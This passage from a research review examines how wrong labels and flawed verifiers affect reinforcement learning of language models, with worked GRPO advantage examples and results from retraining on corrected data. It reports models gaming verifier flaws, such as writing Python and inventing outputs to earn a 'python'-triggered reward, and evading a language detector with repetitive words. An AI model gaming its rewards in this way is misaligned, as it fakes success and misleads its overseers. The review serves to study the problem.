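| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

In every row, the change is in the predicted direction. The evidence that noisy and clean training reach the same final result is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up.

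The collapse in the last row is also much larger than the theory suggests. At the starting accuracy, the absolute value of J/σ in that run is less than a third of that in the run with a J of 0.3 and only false positives. Yet the collapsing run lost 12.6 points, while the other gained 1.8. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, lowering J further. It may also be easier to learn to write broken programs than working ones, which a theory that treats every problem separately can't capture.

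The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that J isn't the whole story. False positives alone held the gain to 1.8 points, while false negatives alone allowed 3.2. Rad and colleagues relate this to the speed of learning late in training, when, according to their theory, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and 1/t if there are some. But that would favour the run with only false positives, which did worse. Their formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. A rough calculation at the starting accuracy of 12.8% gives:

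| Errors | J | Share of attempts rewarded | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 12.8% | 2.99 |
| 70% of correct programs rejected | 0.3 | 3.8% | 1.56 |
| 70% of incorrect programs accepted | 0.3 | 73.8% | 0.68 |

When a model seldom succeeds, false negatives make rewards even rarer, but dividing by a small standard deviation makes each remaining reward count for more. False positives do more harm because they mix the few real successes with many undeserved rewards. By the same formula, false negatives do more harm once the model gets more than half of its answers right. The advice to worry more about false positives may therefore apply mainly to hard tasks, at least for random errors.

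Training can collapse even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4.

### What one false label does

The *Lion King* question, labelled "Kwaheri" instead of "Rafiki", shows what changes when the errors come from labels. The numbers below are illustrative and aren't results from the SearchGym paper, though Zhang and colleagues do use a group size of eight. All the answers are single words, so exact match and F1 give the same rewards.

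| Eight attempts | Advantage of "Kwaheri" | Advantage of the rest | J on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Rafiki, 2 Timon | none given | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Rafiki, 1 Timon, 1 Kwaheri | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.5 |
| 4 Rafiki, 4 Kwaheri | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, no attempt matches the label, so the wrong label does no harm. In the second, one attempt earns 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the attempt that answered "Kwaheri" gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give +2.47 and −0.35.) The six correct attempts get the same negative advantage as the wrong answer "Timon". Training also makes their search queries less likely, however sensible they were. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean by penalising correct reasoning.

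The verifier accepted none of the six correct answers and one of the two incorrect ones, so J on this question is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Whenever a label is false, exact match rejects every correct answer, so J is at most zero. It equals minus the share of incorrect answers that match the label.

Averaging over the dataset hides what happens on questions with false labels. Suppose 2.82% of labels are false, the share that the SearchGym audit flagged for factual errors. If the verifier is otherwise perfect and the policy is equally accurate on all questions, J for the whole dataset is at least 0.94. With that value, the theory predicts that the policy will eventually get everything right, only slightly more slowly than with clean labels. Applied to each question separately, the theory instead predicts that the policy will learn the right answers to about 97% of the questions. On the rest, it will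 learn either nothing or the false label, and if it learns the false label, further training will make the error worse.

Random flips don't do this, because they don't keep favouring the same answer. A false label rewards "Kwaheri" on every pass through the data, whereas if a random flip rewards it on one pass, the next flip is as likely to reward "Timon". With random flips, "Rafiki" still earns the most on average as long as J is positive.

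The harm depends on whether the policy ever gives the false answer. If it says "Kwaheri" in one attempt out of 1,000, a group of eight will contain that answer only 0.8% of the time. At one in 100 the figure is 7.7%, and at one in ten it is 57%. When a match occurs, GRPO reinforces it strongly, because a single success among G attempts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), the largest any attempt can get.

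A wrong label such as "Kwaheri", the Swahili word for "goodbye", is an answer the model is unlikely to guess. Wrong labels are more dangerous when they match a mistake the model already tends to make, and these are called model-aligned wrong labels. Outdated labels in a search agent's data are likely examples, because they were once true, so the model may remember them and old pages may still support them. Five plausible wrong labels could easily do more damage than a hundred absurd ones, which is a good reason not to judge a dataset by its number of false labels alone.

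Treating each question separately also ignores the fact that a language model uses the same weights for all questions. Correct labels on other questions train the policy to search and report what it finds, which makes "Rafiki" more likely even though the label on its own question punishes it. But if the attempt that said "Kwaheri" was an unsupported guess, rewarding it may encourage guessing on other questions. The theory can't determine which effect is stronger, so answering that requires experiments with deliberately wrong labels.

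### When a small change moves the best policy

Slightly wrong rewards might also have large effects by changing the optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how this policy depends on the reward function. Suppose that a search agent can answer a question equally well by looking up the answer or by remembering it, and earns 1 either way. If a quirk of the reward then adds 0.01 for answering from memory, the optimal policy is never to search, and it would be the same if the quirk added only 0.005.

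Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action and this remains so for all nearby reward functions. Xu also proves that if two or more actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. A policy that had split its probability evenly between two tied actions would then move half of it to the new best action, and with ten tied actions it would move nine-tenths.

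The proof raises the long-run value of one tied action by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and works backwards to the rewards that would produce these values. No reward has to change by more than ε(1 + γ), where γ < 1 is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards.

The theorem's technical assumptions hold for a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length. Ties are also common when rewards are 0 or 1, because every response that reaches an accepted answer gets the same reward.

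Xu also reports experiments with a 72-billion-parameter model that learned from three reward models, one each for safety, human values and general quality. A second training run with a slightly modified safety reward model gave markedly different results on several safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data had a similar effect. These results are only suggestive, because each comparison involves only two trained models, and Xu notes that reinforcement learning results often vary from run to run.

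In this theorem a small change is one that alters no reward by much, so the theorem doesn't show that a few false labels can cause a large, sudden change in a policy. The label "Kwaheri" changes the reward for one answer from 0 to 1, which is the largest change possible, however rare such labels are. The theorem is more relevant if the policy is choosing between general habits, such as searching and relying on memory. If both habits earn about the same reward on average, a few per cent of questions that favour memory could change which habit earns more. The questions whose evidence Zhao and colleagues found to be missing from the corpus could well have this effect.

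The theorem also describes only the optimal policy, not the course of training, as Xu acknowledges. If training rewards some randomness, so that the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(value/α), the optimal policy no longer jumps when the reward changes slightly. Xu proves that it changes continuously with the reward for any positive α, although it sometimes chooses worse actions. With α = 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 shifts an even split between two actions only to 52.5% and 47.5%, but with α = 0.001 the same bonus gives the favoured action nearly all the probability.

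Even when a small change in the rewards makes an agent switch to a completely different action, the agent loses little of the original reward. Xu shows that the value of each action changes smoothly, although the choice between them does not. It follows that the best action after a small change was already nearly the best before it. For a single choice in which no reward changes by more than 0.01, the new best action is at most 0.02 worse than the old one under the original reward. An agent may therefore stop searching entirely, which is a serious loss if the designer wanted answers supported by evidence, but it would still earn almost the same reward on its training questions. This kind of switch can't explain a run in which the training reward itself falls to near zero.

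## Experiments that inject errors into the reward

Researchers can test these predictions by corrupting a reward that works and seeing what the model learns. Because they still have the correct reward, they can measure the damage. In such experiments, Qwen models have often learned almost as much with 30% of their rewards wrong as with none wrong. But training with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a Qwen model's accuracy to almost zero.

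### Flipping rewards at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematical problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the rewards of all four attempts, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, the model started at 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with rewards reversed for 40% of the problems. At 50%, where the reward is unrelated to correctness, training collapsed.

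The low starting score makes these gains look larger than they are. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 41.6% before any training, using a different prompt. So much of the early improvement probably came from the model learning to present its answers in the required format.

Lv and colleagues suggest that rewarding a wrong answer does little harm because the reasoning behind it is often useful. To test this, they rewarded the model for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The model reached 70.21%, then got worse because it kept revisiting its work until it ran out of space to answer. This is good evidence that the model already had most of the skill it needed. But the result with 40% flips doesn't require that explanation, because J was still positive, at 0.2.

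The theory doesn't explain the Llama collapse mentioned earlier, from the same study. With rewards flipped on 30% of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, but PPO may have contributed. A weak model more often gets all four attempts at a problem wrong. If a flip then rewards all four, PPO can make them all more likely, whereas GRPO would make no update.

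Unlike false labels, these flips probably had no chance to repeat. The plotted runs use 128 problems in each of 150 steps, or 19,200 of the 57,000 available, so the model probably saw no problem twice.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole problems because they expected flips of single attempts to do little except slow learning down. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite when they trained models with GRPO on MBPP, the collection of short programming problems. Each problem had three tests and the model made 16 attempts at it, earning the share of tests passed. The researchers flipped 10% of the test results in four different patterns and used the correct results to score the models on 90 other problems:

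| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for all attempts at a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all attempts at a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but both models did worse when the flips hit attempts separately.

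The advantage formula suggests why. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which points in the right direction as long as p is below one half. A group in which all 16 attempts are correct still gives no update when reversed. But if each attempt has its own 10% chance of being flipped, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 is flipped. If exactly one is, that correct attempt receives an advantage of −3.87. Such updates add noise with no consistent direction, and they become more common as the model improves and more groups are entirely correct.

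With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B tolerated much higher rates. Late in training, its average score was within 1 point of the clean runs at rates up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. Its best score fell to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The 50% score is still above the starting score of 0.487, partly because Plesner and colleagues never flipped a penalty for leaving out the code block, so the model could still learn the format. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one at 20% includes a loss of nearly 3 points. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so their results don't show what a persistent error would do.

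### Planting an error that the model can find

A systematic error, unlike a random one, depends on some feature of the answer, such as its wording, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from a different family, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A program generated the sums, so the researchers always knew the right answer and could add any error they chose to the verifier.

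| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy (%) | OLMo3-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers with formulas set on their own line | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
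| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% with the same sampling settings as in training.

Egashira and colleagues describe three ways training can go wrong. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as good as with a correct verifier. In a plateau, it improves but stops too early. In a collapse, its true accuracy falls, often to almost nothing. They class the random errors as delays, but that label is too mild for the run in which OLMo lost half of its deserved rewards and finished 13.5 points behind.

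Systematic false negatives did little harm because the model could avoid them. When the verifier rejected formulas set on their own line, the model stopped writing them that way. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

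Systematic false positives had different effects with the two planted words. The model trained with "Certainly" began its answers with that word and then usually did the sum correctly. Once every attempt contained the word, every attempt earned a reward of 1 and learning stopped at a plateau.

With "python", the model started writing Python code instead of just adding the word to its usual answer. It had no way to run the code and made up the output. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. At the start, when the model got about one sum in five right, an ordinary attempt received an average reward of about 0.2, while an attempt containing "python" always received 1. The code therefore spread to every attempt, and J fell to zero because of what the policy had learned.

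### Conditional advantage and frequency

To predict which of these outcomes a trigger will produce, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. Let S be the set of attempts that contain the trigger t, and let A\*ᵢ be the advantage that attempt i would get from a perfect verifier. Then

C(t) = the average of A\*ᵢ over all attempts i in S.

Suppose two of four attempts are correct. A perfect verifier then gives the correct attempts an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. C is +1 if the trigger occurs only in correct attempts, −1 if it occurs only in wrong ones, and 0 if it occurs in one of each. A positive C means the trigger tends to occur in correct attempts.

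How often the trigger occurs before training matters too. Egashira and colleagues took three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers and trained a separate model with each of about 60 phrases as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
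| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that tend to appear in correct work spread even if they start out fairly rare, because the model learns them along with the correct work, which leads to a plateau. Rare phrases that tend to appear in bad work are harmless because ordinary learning removes them, but common ones are disastrous. The model trained on "reason step by" repeated its instructions instead of answering.

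This explains the outcomes well but is hard to use as a warning, because computing C requires a perfect verifier, and a developer who had one would train with it instead. The policy also matters as much as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

The amount of error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to accepting them only on one side of the right answer. This removed half of the errors but made the results worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. Making the trigger less reliable did help. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only half of the time, the policy didn't exploit it, probably because solving the task properly soon earned more reward.

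Occasional correct rewards also helped. Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at one step in two. In most cases the model kept using the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

For a search agent, the error that accepts near misses resembles F1 scoring, which gives partial credit for naming the wrong city in the right state. A habit such as answering from memory could act as a trigger if it earns reward on many questions.

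### Labels that match the model's own mistakes

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested false labels more directly. For a chosen share of the training questions, they replaced the correct label with a model-aligned wrong label, which is the wrong answer that the model gave most often. A label matters only if the policy can match it, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* also notes. Rahman and colleagues ensured that the model could match the labels by keeping only questions that it got right between 1 and 15 times out of 16.

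Researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO, mostly on 2,048 questions. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models did nearly as well on the tests as with correct labels. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept their gains even with 70% replaced. Llama models trained on the same subjects, and a Qwen model trained on puzzles about graphs and grids, got worse starting at 50%.

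Llama's training reward in mathematics rose along almost the same curve however many labels were wrong, so the model was learning the false answers about as easily as the true ones. The theory predicts this for a question such as the one labelled "Kwaheri". Rahman and colleagues attribute it to memorisation. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning in correct answers supported the conclusion, and in mathematics Llama's reasoning did so much less often than Qwen's. On the graph tasks the two models scored about the same, so this measure can't account for all of the differences.

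How much a model's wrong answers vary may also matter. Let γ be the share of replaced labels and s the share of the model's wrong answers that match the replacement. If the policy is equally accurate on all questions, J for the whole dataset is 1 − γ(1 + s). With γ at 70%, J is positive only if s is below about 43%. So a model could still learn if its mistakes are scattered, but it would learn the wrong answers if it keeps making the same mistake. Repeated mistakes seem more likely on tasks with few plausible answers, such as counting squares in a grid.

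Rahman and colleagues also tried to make Llama more robust before reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, then on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even with 70% of the labels wrong. They conclude that the written-out reasoning is necessary, but familiarity with mathematics may have mattered more for resisting wrong labels. In their tests with wrong labels, the written-out reasoning didn't help without the mathematical text, while the mathematical text followed by solutions without reasoning gave a modest gain.

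### Can a random reward improve a model?

The oddest result comes from Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several rewards that should have taught it little or nothing. From a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, it gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct label | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
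| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels were again the model's own most common wrong answers, and here every label was supposed to be wrong. Some may have been right. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang found 16.4% of such labels in their own data to be correct. The result is still hard to reconcile with a theory that treats each question separately, because J is negative on every question with a truly false label, yet the model got better at other questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to right, and that earning the reward at least required a readable answer. The model picked up general habits that were useful, whatever it learned about individual questions.

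The gain from coin-toss rewards is harder to explain, because right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, zero. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far a single update can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the highest possible probability, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

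Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing Python code, although it can't run it. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share to about 95%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain in accuracy. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had no such useful habit. Unlike in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the word "python" is associated with failure in the models that Egashira and colleagues trained.

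When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, performance no longer improved reliably. It rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. The 2026 revision of their paper presents clipping as the mechanism behind the gains, and they now say that such gains can occur without the model becoming more capable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. They argue that clipping makes the policy less varied and more confident, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and propose that the outcome depends on how strong the model already is. A strong model gives few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. That would explain why these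 rewards do it little harm, but a large gain seems to need another cause.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions (contamination), so random rewards might just help it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this explanation, and Chen and colleagues report that it found substantial contamination of MATH-500 in the Qwen mathematics models. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation fairly well. Correct labels had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, the competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 points.

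*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions would also be counted as leaked if the model had started using a better method, so this doesn't establish that the answers came from memory.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind compare trained models with starting scores that are too low. A summary by the chip company Graphcore, *Spurious Rewards*, puts the disputed starting score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. The higher figure is almost exactly what Shao and colleagues got by asking the model for Python. If the scores after training are right, coin-toss rewards added only 6.5 points to that higher score, and correct labels added 14.2. Chen and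 colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

These explanations are partly compatible, since clipping could be what strengthens a habit of recalling memorised answers. They do make different predictions, though:

- If clipping is responsible, the gain should disappear without it, on average over many runs.
- If contamination is responsible, the gain should disappear on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, even with clipping.
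- If the model's strength is responsible, the gain should follow its initial accuracy across model families, including on new questions.
- If the starting scores are too low, most of the gain should disappear once researchers use the best available prompt before training.

An experiment that varied all of these together could settle most of the dispute. It would need many runs per setting, because Shao and colleagues' results without clipping show how much the result of a single run can depend on chance.

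### From planted errors to search agents

The researchers chose the errors in all of these experiments, which made the errors easy to study but simpler than real ones. Real verifiers make several kinds of mistake at once, and the combined effects can be unpredictable. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with the rejection of English answers, OLMo's training collapsed. Qwen's was only delayed, because the model switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly".

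The tasks were also mostly mathematics, with some programming and science, and the model usually answered in a single turn. These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning in mathematics largely brings out skills the model already has, but a search agent works over several turns and needs facts from outside the model. Qwen's lower tolerance on the graph tasks is a reason to doubt that its robustness in mathematics would carry over to search.

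Most of the evidence for robustness comes from Qwen models. This is a serious problem for general claims about language models, but less so for Search-R1, whose agents are also Qwen models. Even if every item flagged by the SearchGym audit (20.64%) gave wrong rewards, the rate would be lower than the 30% of model-aligned wrong labels that most of Rahman and colleagues' models tolerated. Label errors would make a search agent collapse only if training on search is much more fragile than training on mathematics, or if the errors reward the same habit across many questions. None of these studies tested this directly by corrupting a known share of a search agent's labels while keeping its questions and corpus fixed.

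## Retraining on corrected data

The most direct way to find out how bad data affects a model is to correct the data, train again and compare the results. Researchers have done this with missing documents, mathematical answers, database queries, medical scores and software tests. Correcting the data usually improved the model, by 2 to 16 percentage points, but in one careful experiment it made almost no difference. Most models trained on uncorrected data ended with lower scores but did not collapse.

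### Adding the missing documents

The closest test for search agents comes from Zhao and colleagues, who repaired the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Three sets of multi-step questions list the documents that support each answer. The copy was missing 295,331 of those documents, so 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions lacked evidence.

If the aim is to teach search, a correct answer without evidence is a false positive. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one of these questions. All eight search sensibly and find nothing useful, but two guess the right answer from memory. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The searches were equally good, so the update can only favour guessing. It also penalises any attempt that correctly reported finding no evidence. Something similar could have happened on the 866 questions with both right and wrong attempts. On the other 2,455,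 every attempt at a given question got the same reward, so those questions contributed nothing to the GRPO update.

Evidence may still have supported some of the agent's correct answers to these questions. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, and a question may have lacked only one of its supporting documents.

Zhao and colleagues added all the missing documents to the corpus and retrained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four methods. One, which they call Search-R1, uses GRPO and rewards only the final answer. The others also give credit for individual steps. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations, IGPO rewards a search if it makes the correct answer more probable, and Tree-GRPO compares attempts that branch from a shared beginning. The table gives the share of 4,125 test questions that each agent answered correctly by exact match.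 Every agent searched the repaired corpus during the test.

| Method | Trained on the old corpus | Trained without the 3,321 questions | Trained on the repaired corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7% | 46% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 44.1% | 46% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 43.7% | 47–48% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 44–45% | 44.6% |

The middle column covers training on either corpus, because its results differed by about a point or less between the two. So the missing documents caused the gap, rather than some other difference between the corpora.

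The middle column is also the best evidence that the unanswerable questions did harm. Dropping them removed more than a third of the training data, yet every method improved. Dropping them gave a little under half of the total gain for Search-R1 and more than half for the other methods. The rest came from restoring the questions in answerable form. However, the results seem to come from one training run per setting, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

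Training on the repaired corpus also improved most of the agents' scores when the test used the old corpus. The Search-R1 agent scored 39.9% after training on the repaired corpus, compared with 36.2% after training on the old one. GiGPO and IGPO also scored higher after training on the repaired corpus, while Tree-GRPO showed no difference.

It is less clear that the old corpus taught agents to rely on memory. If it did, agents trained on it should have searched less. With three of the methods they did, and the IGPO agent averaged 1.7 searches per question instead of 3.0. But the Search-R1 agent searched more, averaging 2.2 searches instead of 1.7. It may have learned to keep looking for documents that weren't in the corpus.

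Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the algorithm. This holds for agents trained on the old corpus, whose scores were within 1.5 points of each other. But on the repaired corpus, the best and worst methods were 4.9 points apart, more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO gained from the repair.

None of these agents collapsed. In a separate experiment, some agents collapsed when they trained for several passes over 9,000 or 15,000 questions, while training was smoother for two of the methods with a single pass over 45,000. That experiment varied how often the questions repeated, not how many had evidence.

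### Labels that really are wrong

Shao and colleagues found that a mathematics model learned almost as much from its own wrong answers as from correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Some of the problems had several valid answers, but the original label recorded only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer because it was in a different format.

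They then built a pipeline to remove the correct labels:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the checker had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of its decisions, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process on a new sample.

The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. The pipeline removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. It may still have left some correct labels in. If only 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time.

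Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the remaining wrong labels than after training on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC competition problems. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5 points on MATH-500, though the two groups used different training settings. Training on wrong labels also worked no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. So the model's apparent improvement in mathematics probably came partly from labels that were right by accident, and most of the rest came from learning to format its answers.

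During training, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as from the correct ones. The wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make, so it could match them easily. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for its existing errors and stops exploring alternatives. Its answers to AIME problems became about 30% shorter. Training made the model more consistent but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. With one attempt per problem, it scored slightly higher than the untrained model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower.

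The wrong labels did more damage when training repeated them. The model's accuracy peaked at around step 200 and then declined. At 64 problems per step, that is almost exactly the end of the first pass through the data. This fits the theory that a false label does harm because it rewards the same wrong answer on every pass.

The average loss across the benchmarks rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. With half the labels wrong, accuracy on AIME also began to fall after about 400 steps. Changes to the training algorithm, even a correction that used the true error rate, didn't prevent this.

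Random labels had the worst effect. When each problem's label was an arbitrary number, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, and the researchers stopped the run early because performance was collapsing. The drop is surprising because attempts rarely match a random number, and a group with no matches produces no update.

Part of the explanation may be that the few matches favour wrong answers. Suppose that 14 of 16 attempts give the right answer, the other two give different wrong answers, and the label matches one of these three answers, each equally likely. GRPO gives rare successes the most weight, so on average a correct attempt gets an advantage of −0.05 and a wrong one gets +0.32. If the right answer is a fraction, only wrong attempts can match. Such updates are rare, but they need not be small, because training software usually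 rescales updates according to their recent size.

### Corrected database queries

Real annotation errors are neither random nor copied from the model being trained, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Each question comes with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The agent can run trial queries before it answers, and it earns a reward if its final query returns the same result as the reference.

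The researchers took 600 random training items. One researcher corrected each item and another checked the correction, and they repeated this until the check passed. They changed 372 items, or 62%. They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected sets, and tested them on questions that an outside company had verified. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original set.

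A larger follow-up gives a better idea of what the errors were. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, had experts go through about 2,500 BIRD items in up to four rounds, and found errors in 61% of them. These are typical:

| Question | Error in the reference query |
|---|---|
| How many users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male? | Looks for more than 10 likes, and counts tweets instead of users |
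| Which movies have the most ratings? | Returns only one movie, even if several tie |
| What is the range of the basketball players' body mass index? | Includes players with missing heights or weights |

An agent that counts users correctly gets no reward on the first question, unless the two counts happen to agree. Errors like these recur across the dataset, so the agent can learn a general habit that carries over to questions it has never seen, which is much worse than learning one false answer. A query that counts users instead of tweets needs the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates. A model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly on only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

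When trained on the corrected items, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 11 and 16 points higher on two versions of the BIRD test than when trained on the original data. Some of the same researchers had helped to correct that test, so the model may have gained partly by learning their conventions, such as how to treat ties. But it also gained 12 and 14 points on two parts of Spider2, a separate benchmark, and learning those conventions probably can't fully explain these gains.

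The experts also rewrote 26% of the questions and 18% of the accompanying hints, so the gain does not come only from better rewards. A clearer question gives the agent a better chance of finding the right answer, even if the label stays the same. The experiment therefore measures the effect of correcting the data as a whole rather than just the labels.

The experts' work also suggests that automated audits miss many errors. Before the experts started, a reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 model checked the items, and it could query the databases. About 91% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only about a quarter of all the errors. The auditor in the SearchGym paper couldn't look anything up, so it may also have missed many false labels.

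Zhu, Choi and colleagues found that even with corrected labels, 32.8% of the positive rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the reference. That share stayed about the same over 300 training steps. In one case, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the agent's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched only because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

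A model trained with this kind of reward still came within 3 to 4 points of human accuracy. A third of its rewards were false positives if a correct query must work on any database, but most of those queries returned the right result on the database they were run on. The benchmark compares results in much the same way, so it could also miss queries that would fail on other databases.

### Corrected medical scores

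In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) corrected MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with questions whose answers are clinical risk scores. GPT-4 had helped produce the original labels. The researchers had five copies of a newer model recompute each score without seeing the original label, and generally kept a new label only if at least four copies agreed. By this standard, at least 27% of the test labels were wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer.

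They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, changing only the labels. Both copies started at 28% on 50 test items that physicians had scored. Training on the original labels still raised the model's score to 38.4%, but training on the new labels raised it to 51.9%.

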